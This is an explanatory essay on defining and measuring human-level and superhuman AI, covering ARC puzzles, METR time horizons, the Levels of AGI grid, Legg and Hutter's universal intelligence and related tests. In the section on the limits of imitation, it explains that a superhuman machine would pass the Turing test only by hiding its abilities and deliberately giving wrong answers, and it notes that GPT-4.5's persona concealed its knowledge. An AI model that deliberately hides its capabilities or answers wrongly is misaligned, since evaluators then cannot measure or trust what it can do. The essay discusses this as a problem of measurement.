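Suppose two people with the same background get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

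Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has usually about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling each enclosed area with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that people find the puzzles very easy. The rules rely only on basic notions such as object, number and symmetry, so schooling gives little advantage.

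For five years, no AI system did well on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on them, and 88% with far more computing power. In 2025 Chollet and colleagues replaced them with ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often require combining several rules, and o3 scored 3%.

That lead lasted about a year and a half. The organisers hold a yearly contest for programs that run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% with an openly available model on four graphics cards. Several agents write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another agent checks and revises their answers. Frieder credits the score to many engineering choices rather than a single breakthrough.

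### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try the controls, work out how things behave, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

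| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none given |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. The standard software keeps only the notes the model decides to write down. The adapted software also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI had argued for this change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the adapted software.

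*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) states the sceptical reading in its title; a harness is the software around a model. This reading is half right. Memory adds about 30 points here, and the choice of set-up can affect which model looks best. Frieder scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with the open model and a single graphics card, after giving each agent files to record the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

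But software that only preserves a model's reasoning can't work out the rules of a game. A person who forgot their own thoughts after every move would also do badly, and that wouldn't be a fair measure of their intelligence. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted score is the relevant one for judging whether an AI system can do what people do in these games.

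ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By one measure, GPT-6 Astra already learns these games more efficiently than people, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

Chollet's definition is stricter, since it also counts what a system has learnt before the game starts. A large language model has learnt from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Vakde instead trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2, far below the best models but with far less experience. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the small network or the best models made better use of their training data.

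A perfect score also doesn't show how a system would cope outside small, tidy worlds where a solution always exists. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls the games "the lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also involve. If so, failing the games is stronger evidence of how a system would handle real tasks than passing them is.

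### Jobs, coffee and remote work

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the rule that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Human workers' performance is the baseline, so the test requires neither a theory of intelligence nor a judge skilled at detecting machines.

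*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, notes that Nilsson soon relaxed the rule. Machines need only be capable of replacing the workers, not actually replace them, because many jobs disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did.

The employment test measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do, but it doesn't distinguish one general system from a collection of specialised ones. A thousand specialised programs could automate a thousand jobs, though none could learn a new one. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general systems that people could teach any job. MIRI suggests giving one machine a vocational exam for every job on a fixed list, and concedes that this is a little unfair because probably no single person could pass them all.

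The coffee test instead uses one task that nearly every adult can do. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the task into a criterion in 2012. The robot has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out what the buttons do. This is hard because the robot has never seen the kitchen.

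Recent robots do well in places their developers know. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither trial is equivalent to the coffee test, because a production line is a prepared workplace and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real kitchen.

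A robot might pass Wozniak's coffee test with help that he did not imagine. MIRI gives the example of Google's driverless car, which a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken as a sign of AGI. Google made the task easier by mapping almost every road in precise detail beforehand. Even a robot that could make coffee in any house might be unable to follow an argument.

Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, combines Nilsson's interest in work with Turing's free choice of questions. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, calls his proposal the Turing-AGI test. It works like this:

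1. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, for example, and then have the candidate take calls and receive feedback.
2. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom.
3. Neither kind of candidate knows the task in advance.
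4. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

Developers can end up tuning their models to the questions in a fixed benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule). Keeping the task secret addresses this problem. The test also rewards learning on the job, which a short exam hardly measures. It involves no imitation, because the judge compares the work and does not have to guess who did it.

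Ng presents the test as a measure of generality, but one trial covers only one job. A system that could do nine out of ten jobs a judge might choose would pass a single trial 90% of the time, but it would pass all ten trials with ten unrelated jobs only about 35% of the time. The proposal doesn't say how many judges or jobs are enough, and the test doesn't cover any manual work. Ng also hopes to deflate exaggerated claims about AGI, and writes that it would be good if every system failed the first competition.

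### Percentiles and averages

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to replace the single finishing line with a grid, "Levels of AGI". One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other grades their performance, starting above a bottom level for software without AI:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
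| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than all humans |

To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. On this grid, Deep Blue was a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was a general system at the Emerging level.

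Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to later researchers, and the choice of tasks determines much of the result. The thresholds are also more demanding than they sound. If ten skills were unrelated, about half of the people who have all ten would reach the median in any one skill, but only one in 1,024 would do so in all ten. Real skills are somewhat correlated, so the true share would be higher, but a "Competent" general system would still have greater breadth than nearly any individual.

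*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets both a baseline and a list of abilities to test. The baseline is a well-educated adult, not the combined expertise of all educated people, and the definition excludes physical skills. The ten abilities follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by finding out which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total score, and 100% means AGI.

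| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

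The project's website gives no score for a newer model, so the total says nothing about the systems of late 2026.

Because the total is a sum, strength in some abilities can hide a complete lack of another. A system that scores the full 10% on nine abilities and nothing on storing memories gets 90%, the same total as a system that scores 9% on all ten. The second system could probably hold an ordinary office job, while the first would have to relearn its colleagues' names and the previous day's instructions every morning.

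It is better to look at all ten scores than at their sum or product. Multiplying the scores would expose the gap that adding them hides, since a single zero would make the product zero. But it would also give a zero to people who can't form new memories because of a brain injury, and nobody concludes that they have no intelligence.

A deeper problem is that tests designed to distinguish between people can mislead when the candidate is a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who helped to develop Levesque's challenge, gives this warning in a chapter for the OECD. A law exam doesn't check whether the candidate can count the mugs on a table, because anyone who sits the exam can do that. A language model may get a high mark and still be unable to count them.

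### One success or success every time

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, is a benchmark of 544 questions that most people should find easy. One question is how many mugs of coffee in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on these questions. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. By that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

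Multiplication explains much of the drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four questions in a row right 89% of the time, and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. An employer who needs 20 easy steps done without a mistake would care more about the 54% than the 97%. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less there than it did with text.

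These scores don't show how well models answer easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. People would also look unreliable on an exam built from questions they tend to get wrong.

SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions, gives some idea of human error. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to state on the website that these people had outperformed every model, including a Claude Fable model that scored 81.9%, but they have struck out the claim. The difference of about two points meant little anyway because the baseline included only nine people.

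METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and then has models try the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

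A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a human 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it can replace an employee for most of a week. Success half of the time is also a low standard for paid work. If, as a simplification, the risk of failure is the same for every hour of human working time a task contains, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

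The time horizon also depends on tasks that someone can mark right or wrong. METR included some work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer can mark, but they don't have a similar supply of marked answers for choosing a research topic.

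### Whether the goalposts moved

People who think AI has long been intelligent say that critics name a task, a machine does it, and the critics then name another. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a version of this criticism to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people dismiss an ability as mere mechanism as soon as a machine has it, in order to keep humans special. The article also reports a friend's suggestion that if someone took today's systems back to 1995, most people there would call their intelligence humanlike.

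The reply is that each success taught researchers something about the test. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an online essay, suggests that we are learning as much about the question of whether a machine can be intelligent as about the answer. Chess is the clearest case. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They added that there might be a method as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, though they saw no sign of one. Deep Blue's massive search turned out to be such a method. Critics who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were applying a reservation that Newell had stated 39 years earlier.

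The reply also works for Winograd schemas, because the models that solved them lacked other abilities that the schemas were supposed to require. Whether it works in other cases depends on the new test. Replacing a test is reasonable when a system passes it but fails at something most people find easy, because the old test was then narrower than its designers had hoped. But a new test that most people would fail does not measure human-level intelligence.

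The ARC series may soon require more than ordinary human ability. Its designers have always said they want to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so they plan to make a harder version after each success. People could solve the tasks up to ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, is supposed to require genuinely new ideas, according to Faisal. If ordinary people also find the tasks hard, a model that fails them could still be at human level.

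### The argument in 2026

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called GPT-6 Astra AGI when the company released it in September 2026. The label also matters legally, because some companies define AGI in their contracts. Gary Marcus, who had criticised the Eugene Goostman contest in 2014, disputed Brockman's claim the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He found the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it played, but he denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves AGI, despite the benchmark's name. He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. To his knowledge, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

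METR's November results support part of this prediction, since the models did well on checkable tasks and poorly at designing tests. But few people could design a test that METR's staff would find useful, so falling short of specialists on that task isn't the same as falling short of human level. Brockman's side can also point out that people's abilities are uneven. Scientific American makes this point about human memory, which holds far less than a computer's. Hardly anyone could prove a theorem, write a contract and translate a conversation, and current models do all three.

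Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. If human level means what an ordinary adult can do with text in an hour, the leading models have reached it and usually exceed it. That is already a substantial achievement, and Marcus's objections don't undermine it. If human level means that one system could learn any job a person can learn, as Nilsson wanted, the evidence is much weaker. The best models still misread simple pictures often enough to matter, and the robot trials of November 2026 took place on a prepared production line and in a simulator. Ng's test would help settle the dispute over office work if enough judges set enough different jobs.

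## What superintelligence means and why imitation cannot detect it

Every criterion for human-level intelligence compares a machine with some group of people, and much of the disagreement is about which group to use. A superintelligent machine would far outperform all of these groups. To recognise one, an observer has to measure how far it exceeds people, which an imitation test cannot do.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

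The idea of superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Turing's. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any engineer could, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

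Good's "all" is strict, because a single intellectual activity in which some clever person could match the machine would disqualify it. Speed alone would not have been enough for him either. In organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he already credits machines with greater speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people with greater imagination.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he listed social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Such an intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than a single brain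 in many fields, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Most people now use the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a superintelligence as any intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). Bostrom allows a few exceptions, which Good does not, but both require a large margin. In Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a system counts as "Superhuman" if it outperforms all humans by any margin.

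The book also describes "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. This is a much higher standard, because a machine that beats the best physicist at physics may still know and discover less than all the world's physicists together.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and each would require different evidence.

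A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one. It would need only seconds to read a book and an afternoon to write a PhD thesis. Four hours would give it 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without a break. An observer would need to confirm that the thesis was as good as a person's and measure how much faster it was written. The advantage would be harder to see in work that depends on the outside world, because cells that take a week to grow would still take a week.

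Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance in many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current system. Current systems include companies and research fields, so an observer has to compare the collective with those rather than with one person.

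A group's achievements need not grow in proportion to its size, so they have to be measured directly. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the three forms of superintelligence, points out that ten people looking for the same fact online would find it only slightly sooner than one, whereas a single person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times as fast. A reader commenting on the guide reports that significant advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000. Another reader replies that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Either way, a million copies of a program need not do a million times the work of one.

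A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but, in the words of Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. This is the hardest form to recognise, because no human answer exists for comparison. Observers would have to rely on problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. If a machine splits a huge number into two factors, anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them, but they could not check a fifty-year plan for a country's economy in this way.

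Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, called this an odd conclusion about a mind that is only faster. His objection is reasonable, since a dog that thought a million times faster might still never learn algebra. But human researchers already design AI systems, so faster human-like minds could presumably do the same work sooner.

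### The ceiling on imitation

A perfect performance in Turing's game means that judges cannot tell the machine from a person. For a machine with more than human ability, this has an awkward consequence:

1. If the machine displays an ability that no person has, a judge can use it to identify the machine.
2. To play perfectly, the machine must therefore hide every such ability.
3. A machine at human level and a machine far above it will then give the same kinds of answer, and each will win about half of its games.
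4. The result therefore cannot show how far above human level a machine is.

In Turing's example of an addition sum, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and then gives the wrong total. The judge cannot tell whether the player is a person who forgot to carry a digit, a machine that adds as badly as a person, or a machine that computed the right total at once, waited, and deliberately gave a wrong one.

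For Bostrom's simulated brain, a thirty-second pause would last about three and a half days. To pass as human, it would have to hide its speed, which is what makes it superintelligent. The message delays in the San Diego experiments hid any such advantage the models had.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, more than the 50% a perfect imitation would win. That was arguably a superhuman result at one task, seeming human to strangers in a short chat. But the persona raised the score partly by concealing the model's knowledge, so the extra wins don't measure its other abilities.

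Using experts as the hidden humans would raise the level of ability the test can detect, but there would still be a limit. Suppose the hidden human is a leading number theorist and the judges are her colleagues. A machine that passed a long test would almost certainly match her at number theory. If it could also pass as a leading chemist among chemists and a leading historian among historians, it would have more breadth than any living person. But the tests would show only that it was at least as good as the expert in each field, not that it was better by the large margin Good and Bostrom require.

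### Machines as judges

The game gives more information when it is reversed, so that a man pretends to be a machine. Turing observed that the man would fail because his arithmetic is slow. If a machine can pass as a man but no man can pass as the machine, this is evidence that the machine can do more. Turing also considered a game in which both players are machines, and he expected a digital computer to imitate another machine successfully.

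Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, builds a general definition on the same idea, which came out of a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala. It compares two kinds of agent, A and B:

1. A copy of B acts as the judge. It knows that its partner is either another copy of B or a copy of A, with equal odds.
2. If the partner is A, it has instructions to pretend to be B.
3. After the conversation, the judge says which kind of partner it had.
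4. If the judge is right no more than slightly above half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B.
5. The agents then swap roles. If B cannot fool A, then A counts as strictly more intelligent.

Suppose the experimenter allows a margin of five percentage points. If B is right in 52 of 100 conversations, and A is right in 90 of 100 after the swap, A ranks above B. Human ability no longer limits what the test can measure, because a new machine can be tested against the strongest existing one. Mitropolsky adds that publicity should improve the test, because models trained on descriptions of it may learn to ask sharper questions and to imitate better. With a fixed benchmark, the answers leak into training data.

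Ranking many agents requires the comparisons between them to be transitive. If A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A should be at least as intelligent as C. This is not guaranteed, because C may notice differences that B misses. Mitropolsky proves it only for a modified test, in which the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself, and only for certain agents. These agents must sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and their own imitations must not depend on the earlier conversation. He calls parts of the proof informal, and he had no experimental results when he published it in March 2026.

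The definition also treats knowledge of another agent's habits as intelligence. If developers gave every copy of B a secret password, B could detect any impostor by asking for it, however intelligent the impostor was. Mitropolsky suggests letting the imitator question a copy of B beforehand. This would help the imitator learn B's habits, but not secrets that B keeps.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent that guesses at random is right half the time against anyone, so even ELIZA would count as its equal. Mitropolsky therefore has to assume that the agents are basically competent judges. The transcripts from San Diego suggest that competence varies a lot, since GPT-5.5 became much worse at picking out the person when the model had a persona.

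This definition would also probably rank GPT-4.5 strictly above the students who judged it, although few researchers would have accepted that verdict on its general intelligence. With its persona, the model fooled most of the students, but hardly any of them could have passed as GPT-4.5 if another copy had asked questions in ten languages. Even a sound ranking would give only an order, without showing how far apart two machines were.

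### A score for any agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that needs neither imitation nor a human yardstick. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached this description after surveying some 70 definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their formula is:

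Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent. It can be a program or a person pressing keys, because the formula uses only the actions it chooses.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
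- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all its weighted rewards.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights have to differ, because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

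A simple example, adapted from a coin game in their paper, shows how the sum works. The agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show no heads, one head or two. It plays ten rounds and earns 0.1 for each correct guess. In one environment the coins always show two heads. In the other they are fair, so one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. If the shortest programs for these environments take 3 bits and 6 bits, the environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/64.

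| Agent | Expected reward, always two heads | Expected reward, fair coins | Score | Score if the program lengths are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn: always guesses one head | 0 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| Cautious: guesses one head first, then two for as long as every toss has shown two | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.120 | 0.076 |
| Bold: guesses two heads until a toss shows anything else, then one | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.132 | 0.074 |

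The cautious agent's score, for example, is 1/8 × 0.90 + 1/64 × 0.49 = 0.120. The bold agent does best because it first assumes it is in the simpler world and drops that assumption when the evidence contradicts it.

Human ability has no special place on this scale. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that makes perfect inferences and always chooses the best action. A superintelligence would score between the best people and AIXI, and its lead over people could be measured as the difference in their scores.

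Nobody can calculate that number, because finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs may run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this obstacle, the halting problem, as one of the measure's two major limitations. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call finding a substitute for K the key challenge. One candidate also takes a program's running time into account.

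The score also depends on the reference machine, as the last column of the table shows. On a different computer, the program for fair coins might be shorter. If the two programs' lengths were swapped, the cautious agent would score higher than the bold one, although neither agent had changed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the machine with the fewest internal states. That would stop people from picking a machine that suits their favourite agent, but it does not show that this machine gives the right measure of simplicity.

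*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also criticises the score for giving very high weight to the simplest problems and for using weights that do not reflect difficulty. An environment whose shortest program takes 100 bits can add less than 10⁻³⁰ to the score. This matters especially for superintelligence, because a machine could be far better than every human at one demanding science and its score would barely increase.

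### Compression as a test

Hector Zenil and his colleagues at King's College London built a test that researchers can run, called SuperARC after Chollet's puzzles. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the test as measuring prediction as well as abstraction, which the team treats as the ability to compress data.

The instruction "write 01 five hundred times" produces a sequence of 1,000 digits that begins 010101. The instruction is much shorter than the sequence, and the rule behind it also gives the next digit. A program that says "print" and then lists all 1,000 digits reproduces the same data, but it compresses nothing and gives no way to continue the sequence. The team proved mathematically that compression and prediction are equivalent. If a sequence is truly random, no short rule exists and even an ideal system cannot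 predict it.

The team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and other models on increasingly complex problems. The models generally produced only "print" solutions, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. Zenil and his colleagues concluded that language models were still far from AGI or superintelligence. They suspected developers of tuning models to tests designed around people, and recommended combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules.

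These results describe models from April 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do. Zenil had partly changed his mind by June 2026. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he said the supporters of deep learning were more right than he had believed. He also said recent systems had solved old mathematical problems "in a very creative way", though he partly credited the symbolic software connected to them.

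In the Nautilus interview, Zenil defines a superintelligence as a system that is "flawless" at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. This definition doesn't limit the standard to human performance, but no system can meet it, because no program can find the shortest description of every sequence, for the same reason that nobody can compute K. A system that far outdid every scientist but occasionally missed a pattern could easily meet Bostrom's definition but not Zenil's. A perfect predictor that could not hold a conversation would satisfy Zenil's definition but lack the social skills on Bostrom's 1998 list.

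Zenil accepts that such a system might be hard to learn from. He expects science to become "almost like a form of archeology", in which people try to interpret what AI has found.

### Strange intelligence

Bostrom, Good and Legg all compare minds as more or less intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that any single scale for this would be arbitrary. Someone could list every kind of mental task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another list with other weights would be just as reasonable and might give a very different result.

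They call human-like thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with subhuman ability at others. Both extremes can occur in the same domain, so a system might have a brilliant insight and then make an error that few people would make. In their terms, the Turing test measures how familiar a machine's intelligence appears in speech.

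Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that AI may never go through a human-like stage. People who expect machines to act like us before they surpass us could be caught off guard. A silly mistake is also weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence. An image classifier may take a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they are stupid. A high IQ score doesn't show broad ability in a machine either, because the link between IQ scores and other abilities comes from studies of people.

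The argument is convincing against precise scores, but it does not make superintelligence meaningless. If a machine scores 9, 8 and 7 on three tasks and a person scores 5, 4 and 3, the machine has the higher weighted total under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each of them is better at some task.

Whether a machine meets Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains" depends on how the domains are counted. A machine might far exceed people in 19 of 20 domains, or 95%, but be poor at the twentieth, vision. If a critic divides vision into 20 separate domains, the same machine leads in 19 of 39, or 49%. A test for superintelligence therefore needs a list of domains agreed in advance.

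### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, question whether even people have general intelligence. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because we compare him with other people. He is not objectively good, they say, because ordinary computers play far better.

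They argue for specialised systems, with the slogan that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. Because resources are limited, they reason, a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem.

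Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a research goal. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, as well as learn useful tasks they cannot do. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. If a machine and a group of people started an unfamiliar task together, and the machine reached in one hour a standard that took the people a hundred, an observer could say that it had learned that task a hundred times faster. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

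Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These claims can both be true, since a brain that could learn anything computable if it had no limits could still learn only a little of it in a lifetime.

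Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single method works best for every problem. But a measure can be useful even if no system gets a perfect score. The theorem also weights all problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. That weighting is why one agent in the coin games can do better overall than another.

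The case for specialist systems is stronger as engineering advice than as an objection to superintelligence. General systems have done better at specialised work than the argument suggests. Nautilus reports, for example, that ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old problem in number theory. Specialists could also be combined in a program that passed each question to the right one, and from outside this would look like a single very capable system. If it outperformed every existing organisation by a wide margin, it would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if each part could do only one job.

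## Evidence that a system exceeds human ability

Observers trying to recognise a superhuman machine have no better answer of their own to compare with the machine's, so they need a way to judge its success that doesn't depend on their opinion. In a game, the rules determine who wins, so a beginner watching two chess grandmasters can see which one gives checkmate, even if they have no idea why that player was winning. A mathematical proof can be far easier to check than to find, and observers can compare a forecast with what happens. For some work, including much of scientific research, nobody has found a good substitute for expert opinion.

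### Contests with fixed rules

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. People could tell who had won without understanding Deep Blue's play, but six games are weak evidence of who was stronger. If the two had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three decisive games.

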